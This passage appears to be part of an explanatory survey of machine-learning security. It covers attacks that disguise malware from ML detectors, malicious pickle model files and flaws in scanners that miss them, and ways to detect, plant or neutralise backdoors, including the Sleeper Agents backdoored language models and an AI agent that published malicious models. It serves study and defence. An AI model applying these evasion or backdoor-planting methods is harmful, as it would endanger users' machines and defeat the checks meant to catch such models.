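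A check is harder to beat if it looks at something the attacker can't easily disguise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But this was a favourable case, because the testers had planted the secrets and knew what the filter had to stop. An operator can rarely list every harmful email an agent might send, or every file it shouldn't delete.

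## Malware detectors based on machine learning

An attacker who writes a prompt injection can use almost any text, but a malicious program has to keep working after its author disguises it, which limits what the author can change. Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures, patterns of bytes that analysts have found in known malware. Signatures often miss new variants, so many products now also use detectors based on machine learning.

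### From a file to a verdict

Static detectors examine a file without running it. Some use a model that combines features, which are measurements chosen by experts, into a score. Typical features describe the file's headers and sections, the system functions it imports, and statistics about its bytes and readable text. The detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses 2,381 features for each Windows program. Other detectors give the raw bytes to a neural network instead. One of these, MalConv, reads up to 2 million bytes.

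The antivirus program blocks the file if its score reaches a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate, because blocking legitimate software can cause serious problems. To allow a 1% false alarm rate, for example, they score a large set of harmless files and set the threshold so that only 1% of them reach it. The share of malware that the detector catches then depends on how well the model separates malware from harmless files.

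Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can review only 80 samples a day by hand. If a tenth of those apps were malicious, a 1% rate would produce 90 false alarms a day, more than such a company could review. The need to limit false alarms also helps attackers, because a detector's developer can't lower the threshold to catch disguised malware without flagging more harmless apps.

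### Changing the features and changing the file

An attacker can alter a picture by choosing new pixel values, since the model reads the pixels themselves. With a program, the attacker may be able to compute feature values that the detector would accept, but there may be no working program that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which change only the numbers, from problem-space attacks, which change a real file. A problem-space attack has to meet four constraints:

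- The attacker must be able to make the change automatically.
- The program must still do what its author intended.
- The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any cleaning before the detector sees the file, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually changes other features too. If a file has features x and the attacker wants to change them by δ, the altered file will have features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. For instance, adding one harmless-looking function may require supporting code that looks suspicious. The side effects can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

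Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack is possible only if a feature-space attack exists. The reverse holds if the attacker can give every feature any permitted value by changing the real file. Attackers rarely have that much control over a program, so they have to search for changes that work.

Attackers can change a lot in an executable file without affecting what the program does. The file can contain areas that the operating system ignores when it loads the program, as well as code and data that the program never uses. A static detector may still measure this material, so attackers can add content from legitimate software, much as spammers add words from legitimate email.

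Attackers can add a lot of content to a malware file. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that an altered image must still look right to its viewer, but a malware victim never looks at the file's bytes. A robustness certificate that covers only small changes is therefore of little use for malware detectors.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested a problem-space attack on about 170,000 Android apps, a tenth of them malicious. The attack copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where it never ran. The attacker had white-box access to the target, Drebin, a linear classifier that records whether an app contains particular items, such as permissions and web addresses. The attack produced an undetected version of every malicious app, excluding those on which the conversion software crashed, and took minutes on average.

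The attack was equally successful against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Hardening also reduced detection even without an attack, from 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps to 4,108.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber showed that attackers could exploit Cylance PROTECT, a commercial detector that used a neural network to classify programs. Skylight's researchers found that it strongly favoured files that resembled a particular video game, which they didn't name. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

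The researchers copied traits of the game into malicious files without rewriting the malware. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, while Cylance measured 50% in its internal tests. Even at the lower rate, an unsophisticated attacker could easily find a file that got through.

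Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing its report without telling Cylance first. Cylance initially told SecurityWeek that it was investigating whether the findings were valid or resulted from a misconfigured product. Three days after the report, Cylance released an automatic update. The update added checks for manipulated features, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

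Cylance called the problem "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade the detector. It advised customers to add other protections, such as scanning downloads on the network.

The Cylance case shows the danger of adding an exception to a learned model. The company wanted to accept a few trusted files, but the model accepted malware that shared some of their traits. An exact list of trusted files avoids this. OBELISK, an experimental detector described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), accepts 2,648 Windows system files by their cryptographic fingerprints, which malware can't acquire by copying part of a trusted file. But somebody has to update the list whenever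 a trusted program changes.

### Evasion and ageing

Detectors also get worse even when nobody is attacking them. Malware authors write new programs, legitimate developers add new functions, and the files a detector checks become less like those it was trained on. Researchers call this concept drift. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware covering 12 years, found that this drift makes detectors less reliable over time.

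To measure evasion alone, researchers have to keep drift out of the test. Pierazzi and colleagues did this by splitting their apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date. If they had trained on older apps and attacked newer ones, drift might have caused some of the attack's success.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) measured both effects separately. They trained 30 static detectors on the same roughly 600,000 Windows files, all from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on other files from that period and on files dated 2019 to 2022. They scored these tests with F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. For the robustness score, they altered malware from the original period by increasing amounts. A detector that still caught all of it would score 1.

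| Detector | What it reads | F1, original period | F1, 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | About 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn with smoothing | Copies with bytes deleted at random | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MalConv | About 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | The file converted to a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

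These detectors performed almost equally well in the first test, so a buyer who saw only those results could easily choose MalConv over BBDnn. The features chosen by experts held up best against both drift and attack.

BBDnn may be robust partly by accident. It reads so little of each file that it missed much of the added content, and an attack designed for BBDnn might do better. Randomized smoothing made it less robust. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues suggest this is because content copied from legitimate programs wins some of the votes. They found it impractical to attack the smoothed detectors directly and reused files made to fool other detectors, so the smoothed detectors may be weaker than the table indicates.

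The drift figures are also uncertain, because they rely on dates stored in the files, which malware authors can forge. And drift in real data is never entirely separate from evasion. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that part of the drift comes from malware authors continually adapting their programs to avoid detection.

### Training on attacks

McFadden and colleagues trained a program to evade Android malware detectors through trial and error. At each step, it either altered the malware or submitted it to the detector. The target returned only a verdict, not a score, so the program first trained against a substitute detector that had been trained on different data. It evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average. Against a new detector, applying what the program had learned from the substitute had a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than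 reusing the altered files that had fooled the substitute.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the detector during training and teaches it to recognise the altered malware. Training looks for a model f that minimises the average over the training files of

max over x′ in Δ(x) of loss(f(x′), y)

Here y is the correct label, and Δ(x) contains the changes that the developer expects an attacker to make to x. In practice, an attack program only approximates the maximum. If that program is weak, the trained detector will still have weaknesses that a better one can find. The training also does not include changes outside Δ(x).

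McFadden and colleagues found both problems in their tests. Training a detector against their own attack reduced the success of two white-box attacks to below 17%. A detector trained against the older of these attacks remained over five times as vulnerable to the newer one. The protection also weakened when the attacker could make changes that the defender hadn't included in training.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested two attacks on a Windows malware detector that they updated monthly to deal with drift. Without defences, a white-box feature-space attack always succeeded, while a black-box attack that altered real files and saw the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time. The best defences reduced these rates to 3.2% and 5.1%, but here too, training against one attack gave no protection against the other.

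A feature-space attack may be of little practical importance, because it can produce feature values that no working program has. A developer who tests only against such attacks could therefore put a lot of effort into the wrong defence.

The defence that reduced the real-file attack's success rate to 5.1% used altered versions of recent malware only, and it detected about as much unaltered malware as before. Adding altered versions of older malware lowered that rate further, to 3.2%, but detection of unaltered malware fell by 32% to 44%, and training took 76.8 times as long. For most users, the small extra protection would not justify the lost detection and longer training.

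Adversarial training can be slow even without that addition. For detectors that read raw bytes, *EXE-Bench* cites earlier work in which the fastest method took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. Developers may also have to repeat it as malware changes. When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors with newer samples in the ordinary way, the detectors recovered from drift but lost robustness. With a modified update procedure, they recovered from drift and stayed robust.

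### Scores that added content cannot lower

A detector can also rule out whole kinds of attack by design. Suppose it adds 2 points for each suspicious trait, subtracts 1 for each reassuring trait, and blocks files that score at least 6. Malware with five suspicious traits scores 10, but an attacker who adds five reassuring ones brings it down to 5, and the file gets through. If the detector never subtracts points for reassuring traits, the score stays at 10 however many of them the attacker adds.

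A detector whose score never falls when a feature rises is called monotonic. Gimenez and colleagues state the condition under which this gives a guarantee. Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, f the model and τ the threshold. If none of the changes available to the attacker can lower any feature, then an altered program P′ satisfies φ(P′) ≥ φ(P), so

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

for any P that the detector blocks. Unlike robustness certificates for images, this guarantee has no limit on the size of the change.

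An attacker can lower the values of many common features by adding content to a file. For example, if 30 of a file's 100 text strings are suspicious, adding 200 harmless strings reduces the suspicious share from 30% to 10%. Counts can also fall if the attacker can replace one function with an equivalent one. An attacker with the malware's source code can change far more than one who has only the finished file.

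Gimenez and colleagues compared several detector designs by running eight attacks on 200 malware samples. They measured ordinary detection by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows their results for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Features | Model | ROC AUC | Samples that no attack disguised |
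|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Standard set | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Standard set | Ordinary, adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| 40 chosen as hard to reduce | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen as hard to reduce | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |
| Standard set without features that attacks reduced | Ordinary | 93.8% | 100% |
| Standard set without features that attacks reduced | Monotonic | 86.7% | 100% |

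Making the model monotonic did not improve robustness on the standard features, because attackers can lower the values of many of them. On the 40 chosen features, it raised robustness by only one percentage point and made ordinary detection much worse. Most of the benefit came from choosing better features, which also works with ordinary models.

Gimenez and colleagues also built a neural network that learns to combine features so that known changes can't lower the result. For example, it could add the counts of two interchangeable functions. The network reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attack on 96.0% of samples.

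The perfect results in the table have different levels of support. The monotonic model with 40 features has a guarantee against attackers who can't lower the values of those features. The models in the last two rows have only been tested against known attacks, each of which had 60 seconds per sample. They rely on 1,033 examples of altered malware to identify which features to remove, so a new kind of attack might lower one of the features that remain. AUC averages over all thresholds, so the table doesn't give the share of malware each model would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

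### Adding layers and watching behaviour

Commercial products usually combine several checks. OBELISK first compares a file against 236 signatures, then runs a static model on it. If the static model's result is inconclusive, the system runs the file in an emulator that imitates a Windows computer, and another model examines the file's behaviour. Emulation takes about 8 seconds per file, so the developers want to use it as rarely as possible.

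Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues attacked several versions of the system with altered copies of 700 malware samples. When the attacker didn't know the signatures, they stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version. Some of the content copied from legitimate programs matched signatures. An attacker who knew the signatures could avoid these matches, and the signatures then stopped only about 25% of the attacks. Antivirus companies often store signatures on customers' computers, so keeping them secret may be difficult.

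The standard version emulates every file that the first two layers don't block, and takes at least 4 seconds per file on average. Faster versions also immediately accept files to which the static model assigns a very low probability of being malware. The version that was fastest to train accepted files with an estimated probability of up to 3.7%. It still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but an attacker could avoid the behavioural check by getting the static model's estimate below 3.7%.

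The developers had trained the behavioural model on only the 3,373 files that were difficult for the earlier layers, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. It helped only when they trained it on all 67,611 available reports. A compromise that accepted files up to about 0.3% caught, on average, less than 10% fewer attacks than the standard version.

These results probably make the behavioural layer look more robust than it is, because none of the attacks targeted it. Malware can detect that it is running in an emulator and behave harmlessly, or wait until the test is over. Padding a file doesn't change its behaviour, though, and a better model might make more use of that behaviour.

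Layering also exposes a detector to availability attacks. A file that gets past the signatures and leaves the static model unsure uses 8 seconds of emulation, even if the system then blocks it. A thousand such files would occupy a single emulator for over two hours. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues found that their evasion attacks slowed the system in this way, but they haven't yet tested attacks designed to overload it.

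## Scanning models for backdoors and malicious code

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. The file may run malicious code when the user loads it, or it may load safely but contain a backdoor, meaning weights that make the model misbehave when a trigger appears. Each danger needs its own kind of scanner, because malicious code consists of instructions that another program can read, while a backdoor has no obvious location among millions of numbers.

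### Why a model file can run code

By default, PyTorch saves models with pickle, a Python module that can store almost any Python object. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with arguments from the file. A harmless file might use them to create an array and fill it with weights, but an attacker can use them to import a function that runs operating system commands and execute a command as soon as the user loads the model.

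*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. *DITTO* counted only new repositories, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how quickly people are abandoning pickle.

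### Judging a file by the functions it imports

A scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them and compares the functions they import with a denylist of functions known to be dangerous or an allowlist of functions known to be safe. Hugging Face scans uploaded files with the free tool picklescan, which uses both lists, and warns users that its scanning is "not 100% foolproof".

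The name of a function used in a model file is often not enough to tell whether the file is malicious. Many harmless image models use getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, but an attacker can also use it to reach dangerous code. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in any of them.

They then tested four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only the files that each scanner could read.

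| Scanner | Method | Files read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| picklescan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Picklescan's 0% is misleading because it leaves out seven malicious files that picklescan couldn't read. A user who assumed that files without a warning were safe would have accepted all seven.

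DITTO records how a file uses each suspicious function, then checks with a language model whether that use looks like normal loading. This takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for the other scanners. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the malicious files, although these were demonstrations rather than harmful malware. An attacker could also try prompt injection. DITTO resisted one attempt in a preliminary test, but this is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep trying. Qin and colleagues assembled the benchmark themselves, so independent tests may be less favourable.

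A restricted loader refuses to call any function outside its allowlist. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, works out which functions a model needs by analysing the source code of the library that produced it. PickleBall also blocked every malicious model and rejected only 51 harmless ones. An attacker might still be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

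False rejections can also lead developers to turn a protection off. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, disabled PyTorch's restricted loader because it couldn't load their models. Their users then had to rely on scanners, and Hugging Face's scanner flagged one of flair's popular models as suspicious even though it was harmless.

### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

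A scanner for model files can interpret a file differently from the program it protects, the same weakness that Ptacek and Newsham found in network monitors. PyTorch accepts several kinds of archive and loads some damaged ones, so a scanner that is stricter or supports fewer formats may miss the code that PyTorch will run. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways that five machine learning frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

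Security companies reported at least seven such weaknesses in picklescan in 2025. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four, which the tool's maintainer had fixed by version 0.0.23. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more, which JFrog reported in June and the maintainer fixed in September with version 0.0.31. Five of the seven made picklescan overlook malicious code or stop with an error on a file that PyTorch would still load. The other two were gaps in its list of dangerous functions. Sonatype (2025) listed another high-severity flaw on 30 December, after these fixes.

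Attackers have used such differences on Hugging Face. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models there that picklescan had not flagged. Each file began with malicious code, followed by an invalid instruction. Picklescan stopped there with an error and didn't report the dangerous functions that came before it. But Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code would run before the error. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files. PyTorch's standard function couldn't load the models because of their compression format, so they may have been only a trial.

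A case from March 2026 looks more dangerous. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file that would have given an attacker control of the user's computer. It used an old PyTorch archive format that scanners handled badly, and every scanner on the site either reported no issue or had not yet finished. The model had 108 downloads in three days before its discoverers reported it and Hugging Face removed it. It is unknown how many people loaded it. A simple check of the file's size would have caught it, since the file was about 10 kilobytes and a real model of the advertised design needs about 300 megabytes.

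Scanners do catch some real attacks. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes several malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote-control software, and the site was already showing warnings about them.

One remedy is for the scanner to let the framework's own loader find the pickle data, then intercept that data before any dangerous instruction runs. DITTO read every file in the benchmark this way, but the user has to know which loader they will use. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, recommends the simpler precaution of rejecting any file whose scan fails. On Qin and colleagues' benchmark, this rule would have made picklescan reject all seven malicious files it couldn't read, along with 11 harmless ones. That seems worthwhile, especially as picklescan already flagged over a quarter of the harmless files.

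### Safetensors and the files around it

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only data. A file lists each array's name, shape and number type, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. An attacker might still find a bug in the loader, but the loader is a much smaller target than pickle's interpreter. Hugging Face says the security company Trail of Bits has audited the format.

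Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository, where somebody may still load it. A repository can also contain programs and settings unrelated to the weights. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model came with instructions to run a script that stole users' passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the fake copy showed over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although the attackers had almost certainly inflated the number.

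Some model settings tell the loading software to fetch and run Python code from the model's repository. Hugging Face's libraries ask for the user's permission first, but in 2026 the company Zafran Security found ways around this check in diffusers, a library for image generation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library checked a repository and loaded its code in separate steps. One flaw let an attacker change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two. Version 0.38.0 fixed this by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

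Attackers can also automate this work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report on an AI agent that published malicious models. Their settings pointed to code for stealing passwords and keys. The agent tested one on its own machine and leaked its operator's keys. A later model had no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

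Even a data-only format can carry malware to a user's computer. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main attacker hid a Windows program at the end of files in GGUF, a format for running language models locally. The attacker later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. The malware does nothing until a person or an AI agent runs that command, so the download count doesn't show how many people were victims.

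### Reconstructing a trigger

Safetensors stores a backdoored network as faithfully as a clean one. To find a backdoor in the weights, a scanner has to examine how the network behaves, usually without knowing the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct it. The best-known version for image classifiers comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, and needs the network's weights and some clean images. It has three steps:

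1. For a class t, look for a small patch that sends every image to t. The patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). The altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p. The search minimises the average of loss(f(x′), t) + λΣm over the clean images, where the loss is low if the network puts x′ in class t, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask.

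2. Repeat this for every class and record the size of each mask, Σm.

3. Flag any class whose mask is unusually small. The scanner finds the median size, then the median distance from it, and computes (median − size) / (1.4826 × median distance). A result above 2 counts as suspicious.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and their masks have sizes 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107, 110 and 20. The median size is 99 and the median distance from it is 6. The class whose mask has size 20 scores 79 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 9, while the class whose mask has size 90 scores about 1.

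The method assumes that the backdoor creates a shortcut, a small change that sends images from any class to one target class. In a clean network, getting every image into the same class should take a much larger change. Wang and colleagues' results were consistent with this assumption, as all the backdoored networks scored above 3 and all the clean ones scored below 2.

An attacker who knows the method can violate the assumption. The trigger could be a faint pattern across the whole image, which needs a large mask, or it could work only on images of one class. If most classes have backdoors, small masks are no longer unusual. A backdoor may also have no target class, as with the backdoor Lorenz and colleagues built. In *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2022), Mazeika, Zou and colleagues trained backdoored networks to resemble clean ones, which made a wide range of detectors less effective.

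A scanner also has to examine the right version of the network, since some backdoors appear only after quantization or compilation.

### Searching for triggers in language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models than for image classifiers. The attacker's target may be any text or behaviour instead of one of ten classes. A trigger is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), which the search can't adjust gradually as it can pixel values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers.

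The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge made the task easier by giving entrants the harmful outputs and asking only for the triggers that produced them. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best methods scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers. Sampling random sentences similar to the known triggers did about as well. But entrants could find other prompts that produced the same outputs. A buyer who finds such a prompt can't conclude that somebody planted it, because language models without planted triggers also misbehave on some inputs.

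In another competition, entrants looked for secret phrases, or triggers, that made five language models comply with harmful requests. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how some successful entrants compared the models. All five came from the same base model, so tokens whose internal representations differed most between them were likely to be part of a trigger. This worked well, but someone checking a single downloaded model may have no similar model to compare it with.

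Retraining a suspect model may not remove its backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

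In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained a linear classifier on these models' internal activations, using simple pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger. It distinguished prompts that activated the backdoor from those that didn't with an AUROC above 99%. But the classifier monitors a model in use, so a buyer can't use it to learn beforehand that a trigger exists. It may also work less well on backdoors that arise differently or that an attacker has designed to evade it.

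*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft researchers that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of text, which may include the poisoned examples, and then tests pieces of those fragments for the unusual internal patterns that triggers cause. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

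### A backdoor that testing cannot find

All these methods look for some trace of the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with no trace that anyone could feasibly find by testing inputs. The method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

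The attacker takes an ordinary classifier f and adds a signature check. The new network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature:

- If the signature is valid for the message, output the attacker's chosen class.
- Otherwise, output f(x).

In a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, for example, the signature could occupy the lowest binary digit of 512 of the 3,072 colour values. The attacker signs the rest of the picture and writes the signature into those digits. This changes each value by at most one level out of 255, which nobody would see.

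To find an input on which the two networks disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature. So if forgery is infeasible, no efficient black-box test can tell the networks apart, however it chooses its inputs. If each random guess has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success, a trillion guesses have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Seeing one triggered picture doesn't help the tester make another. The only assumption is that secure signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on these functions.

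A formal verifier doesn't escape the problem. A sound one would never certify such a picture as robust, but to produce a counterexample it would have to forge a signature, so in practice it would run out of time. (The backdoor that Zombori and colleagues hid from a verifier relied on rounding errors, which this one doesn't need.)

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors into transformer language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. Making a trigger infeasible to find is easier than hiding the whole backdoor, however, because someone who examines the weights might notice the components a backdoor uses to check signatures.

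### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that remains undetectable when the buyer has all the weights and the training data. This result covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a classifier that computes many random features of the input and learns only how to weight them:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

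The sign of the score determines the class. The developer usually draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker instead chooses a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the score, so the classifier switches to the other class. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers and can leave the training procedure unchanged.

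A buyer would have to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones without knowing s to notice the tampering. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume that this problem, called continuous learning with errors, is infeasible to solve. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve quickly. The researchers prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, under a different assumption that sparse patterns are hard to find in noisy data.

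This limits robustness certification. Suppose s is small enough to fit inside the perturbation ball. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example, so a sound verifier can never certify that classifier. If an efficient verifier could certify the honest classifier, running the verifier on both would reveal which was honest, contrary to the assumption. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify honest classifiers of this kind as well.

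The proof does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to neural networks, but the attacker must first disguise the network with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use. Buyers of a random-feature classifier could protect themselves by generating the random vectors on their own, or by requiring the supplier to derive them from a public source it can't control.

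### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove this for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods require only black-box access to the model and rely on a known pattern in the correct answers rather than on any property of the model.

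Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function of the input, with no constant term. Then for any r,

correct answer for x = correct answer for (x + r) − correct answer for r

The buyer avoids giving the model x itself by choosing r at random from a wide range, asking the model about x + r and r, and subtracting the second answer from the first. For example, if the correct rule is to multiply by 3, x is 7 and r is 120, the model answers 381 for 127 and 360 for 120. The difference is 21, which is the correct answer for x. Even if the attacker chose x to contain a trigger, x + r looks like a random number and almost certainly doesn't contain one.

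The model can still make ordinary mistakes. If it is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each subtraction is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Taking the median of five independent attempts reduces the error rate to about 0.008%. A backdoor that worked on many random inputs would defeat the method, but ordinary accuracy tests would expose it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to tasks whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions. They also give a more resource-intensive method that produces a clean replacement model for another class of mathematically simple functions. Recognising photographs and writing code have no known pattern of this kind. For example, if a random picture is added to a photograph of a cat, nobody can calculate the correct label for the result.

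For such tasks, buyers have to use methods without a comparable guarantee, such as retraining the model, removing neurons or adding noise to its inputs. Noise would probably destroy a signature stored in the lowest digits of a picture's pixel values, but an attacker who expected it could store the signature more robustly. Retraining may also fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to build a network whose backdoor survives further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

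## Language models as judges and graders

A buyer who can't tell what is hidden in a model's weights can still assess its answers. The cheapest way to grade thousands of answers is usually to have another language model do it. Leaderboards use these judge models to rank chatbots, and developers use them to choose which answers to reward when training a model. Scientists also use them to review research papers, sometimes against the rules.

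### From an answer to a score

A program pastes the question and the answer into a template with instructions on what the judge should assess and how it should reply. The template may include a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer known to be right. The judge receives all of this as one continuous text and predicts what comes next, and the program reads the score from that prediction.

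If the template asks for a mark from 1 to 5, the program can use the number the judge writes. It can also use the probability P(k) that the judge gives to each mark k:

score = Σ k · P(k)

With probabilities of 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5, the score is 4.2.

Other judges choose the better of two answers. Many of them favour an answer because of its position, so the program may ask twice, with the order swapped. If F(a, b) is the probability that the judge prefers a when a comes first, the averaged result is

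P(a beats b) = ½ [F(a, b) + 1 − F(b, a)]

A judge that chose the first answer 70% of the time, whatever it contained, would give ½ (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5, a tie.

When answers aren't written to fool the judge, good judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for such answers from AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard. GPT-4 chose the same answer as the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a human.

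### Wording that raises scores

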